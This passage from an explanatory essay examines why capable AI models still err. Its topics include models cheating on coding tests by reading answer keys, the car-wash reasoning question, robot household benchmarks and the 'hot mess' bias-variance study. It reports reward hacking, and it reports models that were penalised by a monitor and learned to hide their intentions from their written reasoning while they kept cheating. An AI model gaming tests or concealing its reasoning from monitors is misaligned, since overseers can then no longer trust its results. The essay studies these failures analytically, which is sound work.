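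Differences in understanding probably explain little of this. All five models can follow an ordinary instruction, and they need no special skill with English to see that reading the answer key is cheating. If understanding reliably produced obedience, none of them should cheat often.

General capability does not explain the spread well either. AISI found no clear trend in its own tests and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. The studies that Rogero reviews disagree. *ImpossibleBench* found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for Anthropic's Claude models. The programming company Cursor reported the same pattern, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another test, SpecBench, found less cheating in more capable models. If intelligence either inevitably caused cheating or eliminated it, the results should not depend so much on the developer.

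How often a single company's models cheat can also change quickly. In the comparison of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated more than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude Opus 4, released three months after 3.7, cheated less than 3.7. This suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour while making models more capable. Newer models do not always cheat less, though. In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, more than a year newer than o3, cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

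The meaning of a low cheating rate depends on how developers achieved it. The obvious method is to use a second model to look for cheating and penalise the first when it finds some. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the second model cannot detect, and Rogero cites research in which models trained this way kept their intentions out of their written reasoning and went on cheating. METR would prefer developers to use the second model to find weaknesses in the scoring code and fix them. Harder tasks can also bring cheating back. In one benchmark Rogero describes, some models that did not cheat on the standard version cheated on a harder one.

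A stranger method, inoculation prompting, uses the model's understanding. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still exploit the scoring code, but doing so no longer breaks an instruction, so training does not reward it for disobedience. In Anthropic's experiments, this did much more than training on human feedback to stop reward hacking from spreading to deception and sabotage. Rogero notes that researchers do not fully understand why it works and have found gaps in the protection. If it works because the model learns something different from the same action when it has permission, then the model's understanding of the instruction helps determine what it comes to pursue. That would support Herd's view that developers can use understanding to set motivation, although here they do so by changing the instruction to allow what the model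 was going to do anyway.

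## Language models: research mathematics beside simple errors

When o3 read the answer key, it did so deliberately and scored higher as a result. Language models that can do research mathematics also make mistakes that have no such benefit, some of them on questions that most people find trivial. These mistakes are closer to the blunders Pinker had in mind.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Seven months earlier, the leading chatbots were telling people who wanted to get their cars washed to go to the car wash without them.

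### The car wash

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where he wanted to wash his car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. *The Car Wash Test* instead traces the question to a Reddit thread, but the wording there didn't make clear what the trip was for, and without that purpose walking is a sensible answer.

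Within days the software company Opper AI had put the question to 53 models, and only five got it right every time. Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* also reports the answers of 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% said drive. GPT-5 was about as reliable, saying drive in seven of ten tries. Many of those people were presumably answering in a hurry, but the result still counts against the idea that no intelligent being could get this wrong. In Opper AI's later poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 still said walk and 12 said drive.

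When a model correctly says to drive to a nearby car wash to get a car washed, its answer is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that the model might have recognised that the car has to be there, or it might treat driving as the safe answer to any question of this kind. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card can separate the two, because only a model of the second kind would still say "drive".

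They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions this way. In one pair, the object to be moved is a couch in one version and a lamp in the other, which changes the better choice. A pair entered the test only if human raters agreed on the right answer to both versions.

| Who answered | Acts on the hidden requirement when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't apply | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
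| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it often reported one where there was none. The best model did about as well as the people, even though the human scores are slightly inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep.

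The models still had trouble when an object, such as the car, had to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 answered these questions correctly only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the ten models recommended driving in 46% of their answers on average.

Those results are for the versions that companies offered in July 2026. Researchers do not seem to have published results of the same test for GPT-6 Astra or anything newer, so we can't assume that current models still fail it. A right answer to the original question would now prove little, because the question is famous and newer models' training data may include discussions of it.

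### Missing facts, loud cues or too little thought

One common explanation is that people rarely write down what everyone knows. A guide to car washes may discuss wax and prices without mentioning that the customer should bring a car. A model trained on text might therefore never learn this, and its wrong answer would then be an error of belief.

A small experiment counts against this for at least one model. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a prompt that made it work through the situation, the task, the action and the result before it answered. With that prompt alone, the model answered "drive" in all 100 trials, and each time it mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. When the same instructions sat inside a long prompt from a commercial product, it answered "drive" in at most 6 of 20 trials, and in one version it never did.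 The mistake therefore looks more like an error of planning than a missing fact.

Another explanation is that the model focuses on the distance and overlooks everything else. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, since the question gives an explicit number, "50 meters", that suggests comparing walking with driving, but never states that the car is needed.

Li and colleagues tested this by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measuring how strongly seven open models leaned towards walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would answer "drive" for the car wash at every distance, but none of the seven did. Their preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips, and was lower for the car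 wash by a roughly constant amount.

A made-up case shows how that goes wrong. Suppose a model's preference for walking is +9 at 100 metres and the need for the car adds −5, with zero meaning undecided. The total is +4, so the model answers "walk". At two kilometres the preference has dropped to +3, the total is −2, and it answers "drive". The second answer is right, but the model still hasn't treated the car as essential. In the actual experiment, the six models that failed switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" even at the shortest distance, but only because it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

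The third explanation is that models skip reasoning on questions that look easy. If so, instructing them to reason should help. Li and colleagues tested four models with three such instructions, which told them to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into parts. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction clearly improved results on the paired questions, with a small gain of about four points for DeepSeek R1. "Think step by step" never changed the difference by much more than a point.

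One prompt worked perfectly on Sonnet 4.6, while these did little. But it was tested on a single question, without a gift-card version to check whether it made the model recommend driving too often. Li and colleagues found a prompt that had a similar side effect. When they asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource in the question was unavailable, the rate at which it acted on requirements that didn't exist rose by 31 points.

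The evidence for loud cues is the best of the three, though it describes how answers vary, not what happens inside the network. More thought probably helps when it is about the purpose of the trip, but a general instruction to think doesn't ensure that it will be.

### How fast the gaps close

A model's blind spots can disappear, so any argument that relies on them has to be rechecked regularly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%.

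ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup by September. With an adapter built for OpenAI's models it scored 99.9%, and in one set of runs it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same model scored 100% with the adapter.

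The two setups differ in what the model keeps between requests, which bears on whether its errors came from too little thought. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. Without the adapter, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, though it scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", which nobody has explained. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Much of its apparent failure to understand the games came from losing what it had already worked out.

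ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is messier. Gary Marcus, whose dopamine drip example Loosemore borrowed, took a similar view on the day the results came out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he found the model impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

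Housework is one place to look for simple errors. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household jobs. Each model had five practice attempts at each job and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten attempts at each job in rooms it had not seen. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

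GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

Most of these failures aren't due to ignorance. A model that fails to load a dishwasher can presumably describe how to do it, and a person wearing thick gloves might drop the plates too. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a broad study of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, gives better examples of plain errors. The model did very well on several robot benchmarks when it could study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. In a more realistic household test, though, it concentrated on the current step and lost track of other things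 it had changed, such as a refrigerator it had left open. It also had trouble telling whether an action had worked. The simulated world kept moving while the model was thinking, so its observations could be out of date by the time it acted.

The open refrigerator has the same three possible explanations as the broken vase. The model may have lost track of the door, failed to predict that the food would spoil, or given the food no weight. The study's description suggests the first, and reminding the model about the door would be an easy way to check.

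These gaps are also closing quickly. In mid-2026 Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and could not control a humanoid without a separately trained controller. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks, some of which use real robots. On five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model still finishes only one in ten, and each success takes about half an hour and costs about $115. Playground calculates that the best language model would finish nine in ten of these tasks within a year at the recent pace, but only about a quarter at the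 slower pace of the past two years.

These gaps may be closing because the models are improving generally, or because companies are fixing particular weaknesses. The newest models control robots much better than their coding ability or general test scores would predict. Playground believes that the companies have been training them specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this. If it is right, the improvement comes partly from fixing a known weakness. KataGo's developers made fixes of that kind, which didn't cover other ring fights. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of a general advance, because its games were new to the models.

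### The hot mess hypothesis

In all these cases a capable system fails in some particular area. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now a researcher at Anthropic, suggested in a 2023 blog post that agents may generally behave less coherently as they become more intelligent, meaning that it becomes harder to describe everything they do as the pursuit of a single goal. If he is right, the failure of a very capable AI would resemble an industrial accident more than the paperclip machine's pursuit of one goal.

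His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group thought something was, the less coherent the second group tended to think it was. This is suggestive at best, because we know a great deal about the contradictions of famous people and large organisations and may fail to notice those of an animal.

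Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among the authors, replaced the survey with measurements. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. For errors measured as squared distances,

error = bias² + variance

Suppose three robots each have to pour 150 ml of water, many times over.

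| Robot | What it pours | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Always 160 ml | 160 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| E | 140 or 160 ml, equally often | 150 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| F | 154 or 166 ml, equally often | 160 | 100 | 36 | 136 | 26% |

D behaves as if it were aiming for the wrong amount, while E seems to aim for the right amount and miss. The last column shows what the study calls error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula based on probabilities, and for programming tasks they compared which automatic tests each attempt passed. They usually ran each question at least 30 times.

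### What happened with longer tasks and larger models

The clearest result is that the longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, gave a different response almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected.

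Harder questions might lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, since most models became slightly more coherent when given a larger reasoning budget. An attempt may run long because the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

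The study compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on a test of general knowledge. Larger models made fewer errors on easy and hard questions alike. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although that second trend was noisy. The results therefore give Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis some support on hard questions and none on easy ones.

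In another experiment, closer to the idea of an optimiser, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger ones had learned the right goal but still pursued it inconsistently. This is the reverse of CoinRun, where the agent kept its skills in new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

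### What the split leaves out

Variance can make up a larger share of one model's error than another's even when the first model has both lower bias and lower variance. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 80 and a variance of 20, and a large one has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 6. Variance makes up 20% of the small model's error and 60% of the large one's, yet the large model's variance is less than a third of the small one's. The large model is more reliable in every way that matters to a user, so calling it "more incoherent" is misleading, even though the term accurately describes the ratio.

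Bias does not always indicate a wrong goal either. Six of the seven open models that Li and colleagues studied preferred walking on all six wordings of the car wash question. This error is consistent and so mostly bias, but nobody thinks the models have a goal of keeping cars dirty. KataGo's blindness to rings is also consistent, even though its objective is to win. Variance is just as ambiguous, because a model that steadily aims at the right answer but has to guess will guess differently each time. The split between bias and variance measures how predictable the failures are. Tracing a consistent failure to the objective still requires the test from the vase example.

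The choice of tasks also limits how far the study applies to the paperclip story. Hägele and colleagues point out that bias has two parts. The first is the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what its training rewarded and what its designers wanted. They believe the second was negligible in their tests, where the target was the correct answer. They worry that it would come to dominate if rewards were badly specified, because greater capability reduces the first part and the variance but not the second. The cheating that training had rewarded in o3 is an example of the second part. The study is therefore not evidence against mismatched objectives that come from the reward, and the researchers conclude that work on reward hacking has become relatively more important.

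They are more sceptical that a model would invent a wrong goal for itself and pursue it consistently, partly because hardly any of the enormous number of ways a language model can behave amount to optimising one fixed thing. This is true, but training doesn't select among those ways at random. Companies put great effort into making models finish long tasks, which rewards the consistency that is rare among all possible behaviours. The frontier models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and the trends could differ in the much more capable systems of late 2026.

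Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. The average amount from four separate attempts by robot F would have a variance of 9 instead of 36, with bias² still at 100. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on science questions. Averaging is less useful for a robot acting in the world, because many actions, such as pouring water on the floor, can't be undone and tried again.

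### There is always a harder task

The LessWrong essay *superintelligent ai will make mistakes* offers a different argument for expecting mistakes, based on the difficulty of the tasks. It argues that however capable a machine becomes, some tasks will remain just beyond it, and it will sometimes fail if it attempts them. Knowing how to do something radically new, according to the essay, comes mostly from trying it and failing, because nobody has yet written down anything that would help.

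He doesn't find this reassuring. In his replies to readers, he says that a superintelligence could dominate people in the usual way, but might also kill them by accident through a mistake in very advanced physics. He doubts that we would be able to recognise its errors. So he is predicting mistakes about hard problems, unlike the simple ones in the smiley-face and car-wash examples.

Some readers accepted the premise but questioned its importance. One pointed out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, and that errors at that level don't make humans any less superior to chimpanzees. Another thought the problems an AI would have to solve to threaten humanity might be well within its abilities. A third expected mistakes to disappear almost completely above some level of intelligence, because a machine could test its plans in simulations built from the atoms up. But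 the machine would have to know which parts of the world to simulate, and even a perfect calculator like AIXI can leave out its own processor.

The argument also predicts errors that people find simple, provided that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines. If people and machines found the same tasks hard, a machine that could do research mathematics would no longer fail at the car wash problem, and its remaining errors would all be on hard tasks. The evidence from 2026 indicates that the order of difficulty differs. A machine may reach the limit of its ability on a task that people find trivial, such as putting a plate in a rack. The essay's argument then applies, and the failure will look like a stupid mistake to people.

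Simple errors can also occur in hard tasks just because the tasks are long. A plan with 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of going right, has only about a 37% chance of succeeding if errors are independent and any one of them is enough to ruin the plan. If the machine notices and repairs nine errors in ten, that chance rises to about 90%. A capable system therefore benefits greatly from checking its own work, which GPT-6 Astra had difficulty doing when the work was physical.

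The essay's author expects that a machine aware that it can make mistakes might become cautious and refuse some requests. This caution would serve the machine's own objective, whatever that was, so it would protect people only from accidents that would also be bad for the machine.
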